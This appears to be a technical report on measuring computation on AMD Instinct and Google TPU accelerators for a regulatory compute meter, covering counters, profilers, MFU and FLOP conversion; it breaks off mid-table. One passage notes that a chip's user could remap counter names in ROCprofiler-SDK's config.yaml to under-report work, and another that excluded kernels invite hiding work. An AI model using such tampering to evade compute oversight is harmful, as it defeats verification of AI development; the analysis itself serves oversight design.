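# Performance monitoring on AI accelerators other than Nvidia's, and whether the readings can be compared

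## What performance monitoring measures and what a compute meter needs

Performance monitoring means recording how busy a processor's parts are, how much data it moves and how many operations it performs while it runs programs. Engineers use it on AI accelerators, the chips that do the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models, mostly to find slow code and idle hardware. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei all supply tools for it. The basic unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or multiplication. Chip makers state the speed of their products in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second.

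Regulators and arms-control researchers have recently become interested in these readings too. Several governments impose requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of computation, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. These rules assume that someone can find out how much computation was used. A compute meter would be a device or procedure for doing this, reporting how much computation a set of chips has performed to someone other than their user.

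Proposals for a compute meter differ considerably in ambition. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets inspectors check it, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of mechanisms for regulation and treaty verification, goes further and considers counting FLOP on the chip itself. In one design, a small security block holds a usage allowance that shrinks with each authorised computation. In another, a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure monitors all instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip. The survey also relays a suggestion from the think tank RAND that regulators could adapt counters already present in Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022.

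### How much computing is not Nvidia's

A meter that starts from Nvidia's counters would cover most of the world's AI computing and miss about a third. By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, Epoch AI estimates, and Nvidia accounted for about half the units and over 66% of the computing capacity. To add up unlike chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them to H100-equivalents: it divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for instance, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart in the same unit, gives this split for the last quarter of 2025 (the percentages below follow from its figures):

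| Vendor | Shipped in Q4 2025, thousand H100-equivalents | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960 | about 65.5% |
| Google | 976 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132 | 2.9% |

Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of TPUs by Broadcom, which makes them with Google, at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the earlier figure in the table. But the capacity all vendors add each quarter has also been doubling roughly every nine months, so Google's share has probably stayed near a fifth.

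A meter that worked only on Nvidia chips would miss much more computing capacity in some places than in others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, or about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which almost 4 million are TPUs. The meter would cover only about a fifth of the capacity of Google, the largest single owner. In China, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of computing power by April 2026, at least by rated speed.

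All of these shares are rough. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in March 2026 the group cut its estimate for one Amazon chip, the Trainium2, from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed volumes. The count excludes Intel's accelerators. The unit measures chips' peak performance, so an idle chip counts as much as a busy one.

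### How the chips multiply matrices

Almost all the arithmetic in a modern AI model is matrix multiplication. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix yields M × N numbers, each of them a sum of K products. One multiplication plus one addition makes a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, and counts as two FLOP, so the whole job costs 2MNK FLOP. (Strictly, a sum of K products needs only K − 1 additions. The convention ignores this.)

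Multiplying two 8192 × 8192 matrices in bf16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, takes 8192³ = 2³⁹ MACs, which is 2 × 8192³ = 2⁴⁰ FLOP, or about 1.1 trillion. This *reference multiplication* is a good test for any monitoring tool because its FLOP count can be worked out in advance. If a tool's reading differs from 2⁴⁰, the difference must come from the chip, the software that drives it, or the tool.

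Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators are SIMT chips, in which many threads execute the same instruction on different data. A program that runs on an accelerator is called a *kernel*. The kernel that performs the multiplication cuts the output matrix into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a block of threads. The threads fetch the matching strips of the two input matrices into nearby memory. They could then do the sums one number at a time on general arithmetic units, but current chips have matrix units that multiply two small tiles and add the result to a running total in one instruction. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), in which Nvidia engineers describe monitoring their company's chips, reports that each of the H100's processor blocks performs 4,096 FLOP per clock cycle on its matrix unit, 16 times the 256 it performs on its general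 units.

The amount of computation per instruction varies between chip generations. On Nvidia's V100 of 2017, a single matrix instruction covers a 16 × 16 × 16 tile, or 8,192 FLOP. On the next generation, the tile is 16 × 8 × 16, or 4,096 FLOP. The reference multiplication therefore takes about 134 million instructions on the older chip and 268 million on the newer one. Converting an instruction count into FLOP requires knowing the FLOP per instruction for that chip.

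A systolic array, the design behind Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, is a grid of multipliers that works without threads of this kind. In a common arrangement, each cell first loads one number from the first matrix and keeps it. Numbers from the second matrix then enter at one edge and move one cell further each clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the number passing through by the one it holds, adds the partial sum from its neighbor, and passes the new sum on without writing it to memory. Finished results leave at the far edge. Once data has filled it, a 128 × 128 grid performs 16,384 MACs per cycle, so the reference multiplication would keep one such grid busy for 2²⁵ cycles, about 34 million. A smaller matrix that occupies only half the columns takes just as many cycles per row of input, so a count of busy cycles can overstate the useful arithmetic.

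SIMT chips have a similar problem with tiles. If a kernel uses tiles 192 columns wide, it needs 43 of them to cover 8,192 columns, so the hardware works on 8,256 columns, the last 64 of them zeros. Pedersen and colleagues measured the excess on two Nvidia chips, using the version of Nvidia's Nsight Compute tool from a November 2025 software bundle. For square matrices of 4,096 and up whose sides were multiples of 128, the hardware executed 2–3% more FLOP than 2MNK on average, and at most 9% more. An accurate counter could therefore read a few percent above 2⁴⁰ for the reference multiplication.

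### Peak throughput, duty cycle, MFU and HFU

A chip's *peak throughput* is the number of FLOP it can perform per cycle multiplied by its highest clock speed. For 16-bit matrix arithmetic on the H100, this is 989 trillion FLOP/s. At that rate, the reference multiplication would take 1.1 milliseconds. The peak depends on the number format, and as a rule of thumb, halving the precision doubles it.

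Utilization figures compare what a chip did with what it could have done, but vendors use the word in conflicting ways. The crudest measure is the *duty cycle*, the share of time in which the chip was executing any program at all. It counts a kernel as activity even when the kernel spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that when memory speed limits the work, the utilization a GPU reports can stay high while the arithmetic rate drops.

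Model developers mostly quote *model FLOP utilization*, or MFU, in a form that *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) traces to Google's PaLM language model of 2022:

MFU = (tokens processed per second × FLOP per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s

A token is a word or piece of a word. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the usual formula for training compute, 6 FLOP per token for each of the model's parameters. The forward pass through the model takes 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. A further term covers attention, the step that relates each token to the others.

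For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calculates MFU without using any counter in the chip. It estimates the model's arithmetic from the parameters active for each token, leaves out the attention term (about 2% of the total for this model), and divides the resulting rate by the Nvidia B300's peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. MFU was 21% during steady pretraining, or about 470 trillion FLOP/s of model arithmetic per chip. Including the slow warm-up after restarts lowered the average to 18%.

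To save memory, training runs often discard intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass. MFU deliberately excludes this recomputation, while *hardware FLOP utilization*, or HFU, includes everything the chip executed. If a run repeats its entire forward pass, the chip executes 8 FLOP per parameter and token instead of 6, and an MFU of 21% corresponds to an HFU of 28%. Whoever writes the rules for a compute meter has to choose between the two measures.

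These ratios also indicate how much a registry of chip-hours could overstate the computation done. An H100 performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour at its 16-bit peak, and about twice that at its 8-bit peak. Pedersen and colleagues found that training jobs on a group of Nvidia's internal clusters averaged about 20% MFU over two weeks, counting only the jobs that reported it. Multiplying chip-hours by peak throughput would overstate the model arithmetic of such jobs about fivefold. The result may still be good enough as an upper bound, to show that a forbidden run could not have taken place.

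### Where a reading comes from

Two percentages that look alike on a dashboard may be measured in different ways. A *performance counter* is a register in the chip that increments when a given event occurs, such as an instruction or a busy cycle. Nvidia's Tensor Pipe Activity uses counters. The hardware counts the cycles in which the matrix units were executing and divides by the total number of cycles, so one reading gives the true average for the interval. A *periodic sample* records a value only at the moment software reads it. The clock speed that Nvidia's monitoring software reports is a sample, and Pedersen and colleagues saw the clock move by hundreds of megahertz several times a second even under a steady load. To estimate the share of peak FLOP/s, they multiply the share of busy cycles by the clock speed relative to its maximum. Their estimate therefore combines an exact count with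 a noisy sample, and they average over many readings to reduce the noise.

An *event trace* lists what ran on the chip and when each piece began and ended. Traces can also include operation counts, but the chip may not have measured them. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark that works from traces of AI workloads, computes MFU for TPUs by adding up FLOP figures that XLA, Google's compiler, attaches to the events. The event times are measured, but the FLOP figures are a *static estimate*, which a compiler or formula derives from the program without measuring its execution. For GPU traces, the benchmark uses a formula based on the model's design instead, so it calculates MFU differently for different chips.

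Static estimates can be badly wrong. One training job on 288 Nvidia GPUs had a reported MFU of 54.27%, which seemed to place it among the best in the fleet, but the estimate from hardware counters was 25.58%. Pedersen and colleagues traced the gap to a FLOP formula that did not fit part of the model's design. Counters are more reliable but still imperfect. In controlled matrix multiplications, the counter-based estimate was within 2 percentage points of MFU after correction for padding. Across 608 production jobs, the correlation between the two was 0.78, so they still disagreed a fair amount on individual jobs, partly because of errors in the formulas.

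How long a tool can stay on also matters. A *profiler* records in detail what a program does, usually for a short period, and slows the program somewhat. *Telemetry* collects a few readings continuously, with little overhead, while the chip is in normal use. Profilers give better FLOP counts. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (2025) reports operation counts for one simulation code on chips from three vendors, and its developers needed a different profiler for each: rocprof for AMD (ROCm 6.3.1), Nsight Compute for Nvidia (CUDA 12.8) and GTPin for Intel (oneAPI 2025.0.0). For the largest run, on 9,000 nodes, they profiled one process in eight and multiplied the count by eight. That is reasonable when all processes do similar work and nobody has a motive to hide anything, but a compute meter could not rely on either condition.

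### Questions for every chip

A meter built on a vendor's figure inherits the figure's faults, so the same questions apply to every chip:

- Is the figure documented, precisely enough that an outsider could say what it should read for the reference multiplication?
- Is it exact, sampled or estimated?
- Which software produces it: the chip's driver, a profiler, a compiler, or the user's own training code?
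- Can it run all the time, on every job, without slowing the work down?

Nvidia's Tensor Pipe Activity does fairly well by this standard. It has a clear definition, the hardware averages it exactly, and Nvidia's monitoring software, DCGM, can read it on any job without changes to the user's code and, according to Pedersen and colleagues, without slowing the job. But it measures cycles, and a compute meter needs FLOP. The counter registers activity in the matrix units regardless of number format, so a reading of 50% on an H100 could mean about 500 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit format or twice that in an 8-bit one. To convert the reading into an amount of computation, the meter would need to get the format from another source.

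## AMD Instinct: counting matrix operations with ROCm tools

AMD's Instinct accelerators count the matrix operations they perform as well as busy cycles, with separate counters for the main number formats. Nvidia's Tensor Pipe Activity doesn't include these operation counts. Converting an AMD count into FLOP takes one multiplication and doesn't require guessing the format. Collecting the counts continuously is harder, because AMD wrote its counter software for engineers who want to speed up a program, and the most detailed way of using it changes how the program runs.

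The relevant chips, the MI200, MI300 and MI350 series, are built from compute units. On the MI250X, in the MI200 series, each compute unit has four matrix units, which AMD calls Matrix Cores, and four vector units for other arithmetic. Threads run in groups of 64, called *wavefronts*. A vector instruction usually performs one operation, such as an addition, in each thread of a wavefront. AMD calls its matrix instructions MFMA, for matrix fused multiply-add.

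### The tools

ROCm is AMD's software platform for running programs on its GPUs. Its ROCprofiler-SDK library reads the performance counters and records event traces. The library's manual for release 1.1.0, AMD's *Rocprofiler SDK* (2026), is dated 25 May 2026. Most users reach the library through rocprofv3, a command-line program that starts a job, collects the counters they name, and writes the values for each kernel to a file. It can also attach to a running job to collect counters.

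ROCm Compute Profiler, formerly Omniperf, collects many of the same counters and calculates rates and percentages from them, such as bf16 matrix FLOP per second or the share of cycles in which the matrix units were busy.

AMD SMI is a tool for administrators. It reports temperature, power, clock speed, memory use and an activity percentage while jobs run normally, so this report classes it as a telemetry tool and the other three as profilers. AMD SMI does not report how many operations the chip performed.

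AMD is retiring the older command-line tools, rocprof and rocprofv2, in favor of rocprofv3. Much of the published evidence on AMD's counters still comes from rocprof, including the operation counts in *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale*. The counters are built into the chip, so retiring a tool doesn't remove them, but a new tool can read, add up or label them differently.

### Collecting a count, step by step

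The user first chooses which counters to collect. For the reference multiplication, the relevant counter is SQ_INSTS_VALU_MFMA_MOPS_BF16, which counts matrix operations on bf16 inputs. The user then puts the chosen counters into a profile, which is valid only for the device it was made for. AMD's *ROCprofiler-SDK counter collection services* explains that a data center with several kinds of Instinct chip therefore needs several profiles.

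The chip can record only a limited number of events at once, so the chosen counters may not all fit into one round of recording, called a *pass*. With the old rocprof, users wrote the counters into a text file and each line became one pass, according to the slides *AMD GPU Performance Analysis Tools*. rocprofv3 takes the counters from the --pmc option, and AMD's *Using rocprofv3* warns that the job fails if they do not all fit into a single pass.

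This limit matters for a compute meter, because a full FLOP count needs many counters. Covering FP16, bf16, FP32 and FP64 takes four matrix counters, plus nine vector counters for additions, multiplications and fused multiply-adds in the three formats that have them. AMD offers three ways to collect more counters than fit:

- The user runs the whole program several times and collects a different group each time. The groups belong together only if every run does the same work.
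- The profiler switches to another group from one kernel launch to the next. Each counter then covers only some of the launches, and a total for the job becomes an estimate.
- The profiler runs each kernel several times and restores the chip's memory in between. This feature, *kernel replay*, is experimental, and it multiplies the work the chip has to do.

A meter that confined itself to matrix operations would need far fewer counters and might avoid the problem.

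The third step is to choose between two modes. In *dispatch counting*, the profiler records the counters separately for each kernel launch. In *device counting*, it records totals for all activity on the chip over a period of time, without splitting them by kernel.

Finally, the user has to add up the values. The same counter usually exists in many hardware blocks, and a collection returns a value from each. Adding them up matters more on the MI300 series, where software treats several compute dies, which AMD calls XCDs, as a single device. An MI300X has eight XCDs. On the MI200 series, each die appears as its own device. Each die is divided into shader engines, and most compute counters exist once per shader engine.

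In AMD's software, the expression reduce(X,sum) adds all the copies of counter X into one number for the device. If the reference multiplication were spread evenly over eight dies, a tool that read only the first die's counter would report an eighth of the total. AMD's formulas use the sum for events but the maximum for active cycles, because the dies run at the same time and adding their cycles would count the same moment eight times.

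A script written for an MI300X can select the values of the second die alone. On an MI200 device, which has no die dimension, the same request discards every value of the counter. AMD therefore advises developers to query each counter's layout at run time. An MI350X also has eight dies, and AMD lets operators divide it into two, four or eight isolated partitions. A meter would have to collect from every partition to cover the whole chip.

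### Why per-kernel counting cannot stay on

Dispatch counting is more informative because it gives a count for each kernel, along with the kernel's name. To keep these counts separate, however, the profiler runs only one kernel on the chip at a time. Training jobs that span many chips commonly run communication kernels, which exchange data with the other chips, at the same time as the kernels that do the arithmetic. Dispatch counting prevents this overlap, so it slows the job down and measures a different schedule from the one the job normally follows.

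The profiler can also stop a job. Suppose one kernel waits in a loop for data from a second kernel that is meant to run at the same time. If the waiting kernel starts first, the profiler holds the second one back until the first has finished, but the first cannot finish without the second's data. AMD acknowledges this deadlock and suggests writing programs without such pairs of kernels, excluding the affected kernels from counting, or switching to device counting. A regulator could hardly dictate how developers write their kernels, and excluding some kernels from a meter would give people an incentive to move work into them.

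The remaining option is device counting, for which AMD directs users to RDC, its own data-center tool, and PAPI, a library that also covers other vendors' chips. Device counting does not force kernels to run one after another. It doesn't record kernel names, but a compute meter needs only the total. Each count covers a set period, so a meter would have to start a new period as soon as the last one ended, or it would miss whatever ran in between. AMD also doesn't allow device counting and per-kernel counting at the same time, so a permanent meter could interfere with engineers who want to profile their own kernels.

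### From counter values to FLOP

AMD's *MI300 and MI200 Series performance counters and metrics* lists five matrix-operation counters. Their names begin with SQ_INSTS_VALU_MFMA_MOPS and end in F16, BF16, F32, F64 or I8 (8-bit integers). AMD defines each as the number of matrix operations "in the unit of 512".

The fullest published account of how to use them is by Schieffer, Medeiros and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Performance, Power Efficiency, and Programmability of AMD Matrix Cores*. For double precision, they calculate:

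FLOP = 512 × matrix + 64 × (add + mul) + 128 × fma

Here *matrix* stands for the counter SQ_INSTS_VALU_MFMA_MOPS_F64, and *add*, *mul* and *fma* stand for the vector counters SQ_INSTS_VALU_ADD_F64 and its counterparts for multiplications and fused multiply-adds. The first term covers the matrix units. Their counter rises by one for every 512 operations, so multiplying it by 512 gives the number of FLOP. The other terms cover the vector units, whose counters record instructions. A vector addition or multiplication runs in 64 threads and contributes 64 FLOP, while a fused multiply-add does two operations per thread and contributes 128. Replacing F64 with another format in the counter names gives the formula for that format, and the total for a program is the sum over the formats. The weights agree with slides by AMD (2022), which count one FLOP for an addition or a multiplication and two for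 a fused multiply-add.

Raw instruction counts depend on which matrix instruction is used, a problem that counting in units of 512 FLOP avoids. The MI250X has two main matrix instructions for FP16 inputs. One covers a 16 × 16 × 16 tile (8,192 FLOP) and the other a 32 × 32 × 8 tile (16,384 FLOP). An FP16 multiplication of the same size as the reference multiplication would take about 134 million of the smaller instructions or 67 million of the larger ones. The operation counter should rise by 16 for each smaller instruction and by 32 for each larger one, so the total should be the same either way.

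For the reference multiplication, that total is 2⁴⁰ ÷ 2⁹ = 2³¹, or 2,147,483,648. AMD's documentation is therefore enough to predict the bf16 counter's reading, though padding can raise the count, as it does on Nvidia's chips.

The vector units add very little to the total FLOP count. AMD's matrix library, rocBLAS, calculates αAB + βC, where α and β are scaling factors, and does the scaling on the vector units. If scaling takes one multiplication and one fused multiply-add for each of the 2²⁶ numbers in the result, the vector counters read 2²⁰ for each type of instruction. The formula converts these to 64 × 2²⁰ + 128 × 2²⁰ FLOP, about 201 million, or 0.02% of the total.

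For programs that rely more on the vector units, the vector part of the formula is considerably less reliable. AMD's *Pipeline metrics* explains that ROCm Compute Profiler undercounts some operations and overcounts others. Some instructions are *packed*, meaning each thread handles two pairs of numbers at once, but AMD counts only one pair, so a packed FP32 addition across a wavefront performs 128 additions and adds 64 to the count. AMD also counts all 64 threads even when a program has switched most of them off, so a fused multiply-add with a single active thread does 2 FLOP and counts as 128. The profiler also adds one FLOP for each transcendental operation, such as an exponential, while the formula above omits these operations.

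The rule on packed instructions affects research that compares vendors. In *Estimating GPU Roofline Arithmetic Intensity with Off-the-Shelf LLMs and Compiler Artifacts*, Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict the FLOP count of GPU kernels without running the kernels. They took their reference values from profilers on three Nvidia chips and an MI300X. The MI300X values give packed operations no extra weight, so they differ from the mathematical count, and a model that predicted that count correctly could be marked wrong on the AMD chip.

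It would also be a mistake to ignore the vector units, because software can run matrix arithmetic on them. When Schieffer and colleagues ran rocBLAS's pure half-precision routine, the matrix counters showed no activity. The MI250X has no matrix instruction that takes FP16 inputs and returns FP16 results, and the library, in ROCm 5.3.3, did the entire multiplication on the vector units. The vector units' lower speed limits how much work a count of matrix operations can miss this way. On the MI355X, the fastest of the MI350 series, their peak FP16 throughput is about 6% of the matrix units'.

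### Low-precision and sparse formats

AMD classifies each matrix operation by the data type of its inputs, regardless of the type used to sum the results. A BF16 multiplication that sums its results in FP32, as is usual in training, therefore counts as BF16.

AMD's *System Speed-of-Light*, which describes the summary panel of ROCm Compute Profiler, shows how the list of formats has grown. The table shows that list alongside the peak rates AMD publishes for the MI355X.

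| Matrix format | ROCm Compute Profiler reports it on | MI355X peak, trillion FLOP/s | With sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | MI200 and later | 78.6 | – |
| FP32 | MI200 and later | 157.3 | – |
| FP16, bf16 | MI200 and later | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| FP8 | MI300 and later | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| FP6, FP4 | MI350 and later, as one figure | 10,000 | – |

AMD's documentation appears to omit the counter behind the FP8 row. Its counter list for the MI200 and MI300 has no FP8 entry in the matrix-operation family, yet the profiler reports FP8 matrix FLOP on the MI300. A meter built from the list alone would miss FP8 work on that chip, whose users have good reason to choose FP8.

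The MI350 has a single count for FP6 and FP4 operations, so a reading does not show how many used each format. This does not affect a plain total of operations, but it would matter under a rule that gave 4-bit operations less weight than 6-bit ones.

AMD counts 8-bit integer operations (IOPs) separately from floating-point operations. The MI355X's matrix units can perform 5,000 trillion IOPs per second, the same rate as for dense FP8. A strict count of floating-point operations excludes IOPs, so whoever defines the compute meter has to decide whether to include them in the total.

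Counts for sparse formats are harder to interpret. In a sparse multiplication, a fixed share of the values in one matrix is zero and the hardware skips them, which is why the peak rates in the last column are twice the dense ones. If the chip could skip half of one input to the reference multiplication, it would perform 2³⁹ FLOP to get a result that nominally takes 2⁴⁰, and a counter could reasonably record either amount. AMD's definitions of the matrix counters do not mention sparse instructions, so the bf16 counter might read 2³⁰ or 2³¹, or might not include these instructions. Anyone with an MI300 could find out by running one sparse multiplication of known size under rocprofv3.

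### What an activity percentage leaves out

AMD SMI's activity figure is much easier to get than a count, since it comes from the driver at any time and requires no profiler. It answers a different question, though. ROCprofiler-SDK has a metric of a similar kind with a published formula, GPU_UTIL:

GPU_UTIL = 100 × GRBM_GUI_ACTIVE ÷ GRBM_COUNT

The numerator counts the cycles in which the chip was active and the denominator counts all cycles. This is a duty cycle.

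rocBLAS provides a good example of how little such a figure reveals. For the same FP16 inputs, Schieffer and colleagues found that the routines using the matrix units were 2.3 to 7.5 times as fast as the one that stayed on the vector units. The chip was working throughout in each case, so an activity percentage would probably have looked much the same. The matrix counters tell the cases apart at once, with zero for the slow routine and the full 2N³ FLOP for the fast ones, where N is the width of the matrices.

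ROCm Compute Profiler also reports *MFMA Utilization*, the matrix units' busy cycles as a share of the compute units' total cycles. It is AMD's nearest equivalent to Tensor Pipe Activity and has the same weakness, because the work done per busy cycle varies with the number format. Schieffer and colleagues found that a 16 × 16 × 16 instruction on FP16 inputs (8,192 FLOP) and a 16 × 16 × 4 instruction in FP64 (2,048 FLOP) each occupied a matrix unit for 32 cycles. A busy cycle therefore represented 256 FLOP with FP16 inputs and 64 in FP64. On AMD's chips, users don't need to convert cycles to operations because the same tool provides operation counters.

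The profiler's other percentages compare FLOP per second with the chip's theoretical peak, which AMD calculates at the highest clock speed. AMD warns that this may be unrealistic for some workloads. Schieffer and colleagues found such a case on the MI250X, which has two dies. In double precision, one die alone reached 85% of its peak, but with both running, the chip reached only 72% of its peak. Power use had risen to 541 watts, and the 560-watt limit probably reduced throughput. Multiplying busy time by peak throughput would have overstated the work done. An operation count avoids this error because it does not depend on clock speed.

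### How far the counts have been tested

Schieffer and colleagues also provide the best evidence on whether the counts are accurate. They used rocprof under ROCm 5.3.3 on a machine with four MI250X chips and repeated each measurement at least ten times.

One experiment used a small program with a known operation count. Each wavefront performed ten million 16 × 16 × 16 matrix multiplications, and the number of wavefronts varied between runs. With 440 wavefronts, one for every matrix unit on a die, the program performs about 36 trillion FLOP. The operation counter counts in units of 512 FLOP, so it should read about 70 billion. The paper reports that rocprof's results agreed with the calculated counts, but it gives no error figure.

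They then tested rocBLAS, a library that divides the work automatically, by multiplying square matrices of width N, from 16 to about 65,000. For widths of 32 and above, the counts fitted 2N³ FLOP on the matrix units and 3N² on the vector units. The fit failed at 16, where the library seems to use a different method.

This is encouraging for the reference multiplication, because 2N³ follows from the mathematics and was not fitted to the data. But it is a fairly coarse test of accuracy, since the published comparison is a chart whose logarithmic scale spans twelve orders of magnitude, where an error of a few percent would be invisible. The experiments covered FP16, FP32 and FP64 but not bf16, the format of the reference multiplication. They also predate multi-die devices, FP8 and sparse instructions, which complicate counting on newer chips. A reading of 2³¹ on an MI300X is therefore still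 a prediction, though a well-founded one.

AMD warns in its counter list for the MI200 and MI300 that preliminary validation of all the counters is "in progress" and that some need further evaluation. The list also has a counter for bf16 matrix operations but none for bf16 matrix instructions, so users cannot check one against the other as they can for FP16. AMD's *MI350 Series performance counters* covers the newer chips, but some of its definitions are very terse. For example, it defines CPC_ALWAYS_COUNT only as "Always count." The description of the profiler's summary panel contains clear copying errors. It calls FP8 an 8-bit "brain" format, a name that belongs to bf16, and for some chips it expresses a memory bandwidth as a percentage of peak FP64 matrix operations. These errors need not affect the numbers, but they make it harder for an outsider to be sure what a number means.

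Faulty firmware, the low-level software on the chip, can also corrupt readings. ROCprofiler-SDK therefore checks the firmware version before collecting data and does not start if AMD has listed that version as too old.

The weakest point of a compute meter built on ROCm tools may be the text file that defines the counters. ROCprofiler-SDK looks up every counter name in this file, config.yaml, which ties each name to a hardware event or a formula. Developers can supply their own version by setting the environment variable ROCPROFILER_METRICS_PATH, which is convenient for defining new metrics. But a chip's user could also tie the name of the bf16 counter to an event that occurs less often, and rocprofv3 would report the result under the usual name. An inspector would need to verify the definitions file along with the reading, or collect the counts with software that the user cannot alter.

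## Google TPU: profilers, sampled utilization and hardware counters

On Google's TPUs, the FLOP figures engineers see most often come from the compiler, which calculates them before the program runs. The chips also have thousands of hardware counters, which Google opened to outside users in 2026. At least one counts matrix instructions, making it roughly equivalent to AMD's matrix counters on Instinct chips, but Google has published far less than AMD about what the count includes.

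A TPU chip has one or two main cores, which Google calls TensorCores. (Nvidia's similarly named Tensor Cores are only matrix units.) Each TensorCore has a scalar unit, a vector unit and one or more matrix units, or MXUs, which are systolic arrays. According to *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, the arrays generally measure 128 × 128, and a TPU v5p has four in each of its two cores. The TPU v6e uses 256 × 256 arrays. *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*, by Jajoo, Mehta and colleagues, reports the same size for the v6e's successor, the TPU v7, or Ironwood.

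Google's compiler, XLA, translates a model into *HLO operations*, such as a matrix multiplication or several smaller steps fused into one. XProf, Google's profiler, records how these operations run. OpenXLA, the open-source project behind the compiler, also publishes XProf. Google Cloud's *XProf* (2026), a set of slides, lists compiler metadata, hardware traces and performance counters among the data the profiler collects, so XProf can show figures from different origins together. For telemetry, Google offers the TPU Monitoring Library and tpu-info, a command-line tool that prints the library's readings.

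| Figure | Tool | Origin | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s of each operation | XProf operation tables | compiler's FLOP, measured time | the profile |
| FLOP/s of the whole program | XProf roofline chart | one point from the compiler, one from hardware counters | the profile |
| Matrix-unit utilization | XProf overview page and Utilization Viewer | hardware counters | the profile |
| duty_cycle_pct | TPU Monitoring Library | cycles spent executing programs | all of each 5-second period |
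| tensorcore_util | TPU Monitoring Library | samples | 10 microseconds in each second |

### FLOP from the compiler, time from the chip

XProf's most detailed table has a row for every distinct HLO operation, with the number of times it ran, the time it took and a FLOP rate. OpenXLA's *HLO Op Stats Tool* explains the rate as:

FLOP/s = FLOP calculated by the compiler ÷ time measured in the profile

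For the reference multiplication, the compiler should report 2⁴⁰ FLOP. Suppose a TPU v6e, which has a bf16 peak of 920 trillion FLOP/s, finishes it in 1.5 milliseconds. XProf would show a rate of 733 trillion FLOP/s. A related table, described in OpenXLA's *HLO Op Profile Tool*, divides that rate by the chip's peak and would show about 80%. If slow memory stretched the job to 3 milliseconds, the rate and the percentage would both halve, but the FLOP count would still be 2⁴⁰.

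A compute meter could calculate the total FLOP in a profile without using the times, by multiplying each row's FLOP per execution by its number of executions and adding up the rows. This is better than a forecast, because XProf has recorded which operations ran and how often. But the FLOP per execution comes from the compiler and nothing in the chip confirms it, so a compiler mistake would make the total wrong. Mistakes are most likely in kernels that developers write themselves, because these bypass the compiler's standard steps. Google's *Unlocking TPU performance* (2026) warns that metrics based on the compiler's cost model can be "highly skewed or outright non-functional" for such kernels.

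The table also marks operations that belong to *rematerialization*, the recomputation that HFU includes and MFU leaves out, so a meter could calculate either total. The difference can be large, as Jajoo and colleagues put the extra work at about 25–30%. XProf takes these marks from the compiler too, so the separation depends on the accuracy of the compiler's records.

### XProf's normalization to bf16

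XProf offers a second rate, "Normalized GFLOPS/s", that adjusts for number format. OpenXLA's example is the TPU v6e, which has twice the peak rate in int8 (8-bit integers) that it has in bf16. XProf converts to bf16 by default, which presumably means:

normalized FLOP = FLOP × (peak rate in bf16 ÷ peak rate in the format used)

An int8 multiplication of the same size as the reference multiplication takes 2⁴⁰ operations, but XProf's normalized count would depend on the chip. It would be 2³⁹ on a TPU v6e and 2⁴⁰ on a TPU v4, whose peak is the same in both formats.

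The normalized figure is useful to an engineer who wants to know how much of a chip's capacity a job used, but a meter that has to report a number of operations needs the unnormalized column. Even there, XProf seems to count integer operations as FLOPs, while AMD counts them separately.

### Figures that come from hardware counters

XProf's overview page shows an MXU utilization figure for TPUs, which OpenXLA's *Overview Page* describes as based on hardware performance counters. The figure appears only for training jobs, so monitoring that relied on this page alone would have no MXU utilization figure for chips that serve users. XProf identifies training jobs by looking for operations that occur in the backward pass, and OpenXLA warns that some overview data for inference (running finished models) may be incorrect.

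The roofline chart comes closer to a runtime count. It plots a program's FLOP/s against the limits set by the chip's arithmetic and memory. According to OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool*, it shows the full profile as two points, one calculated from the compiler's FLOP estimate and the other from hardware counters. Multiplying the second point's FLOP/s by the length of the profile would give an operation count based on hardware activity. A wide gap between the points would also be a good warning that the compiler's estimate is wrong for that job. OpenXLA does not explain which counters XProf uses for the second point or how it converts them into FLOP.

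Part of the answer may lie in the Utilization Viewer, which Google announced in March 2026. It converts raw counters into percentages, and OpenXLA's *Utilization Viewer* gives the formulas. The one for the matrix unit is:

MXU utilization = count_matmul ÷ (cycles ÷ 8)

The counter count_matmul records matrix instructions, and the matrix unit can accept one every eight cycles. XProf therefore calculates busy time from the instruction count, whereas Nvidia's Tensor Pipe Activity counts busy cycles directly. The instruction count is useful for a compute meter if the FLOP per instruction are known.

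How To Scale Your Model supplies a likely value. A 128 × 128 array can multiply an 8 × 128 block by a 128 × 128 block every eight cycles. The timing matches the formula, so one instruction probably stands for one such block, or 8 × 128 × 128 MACs. That is 2¹⁸ FLOP, about 262,000. For the reference multiplication, this gives:

| | One 128 × 128 array | One 256 × 256 array |
|---|---|---|
| MACs per cycle | 16,384 | 65,536 |
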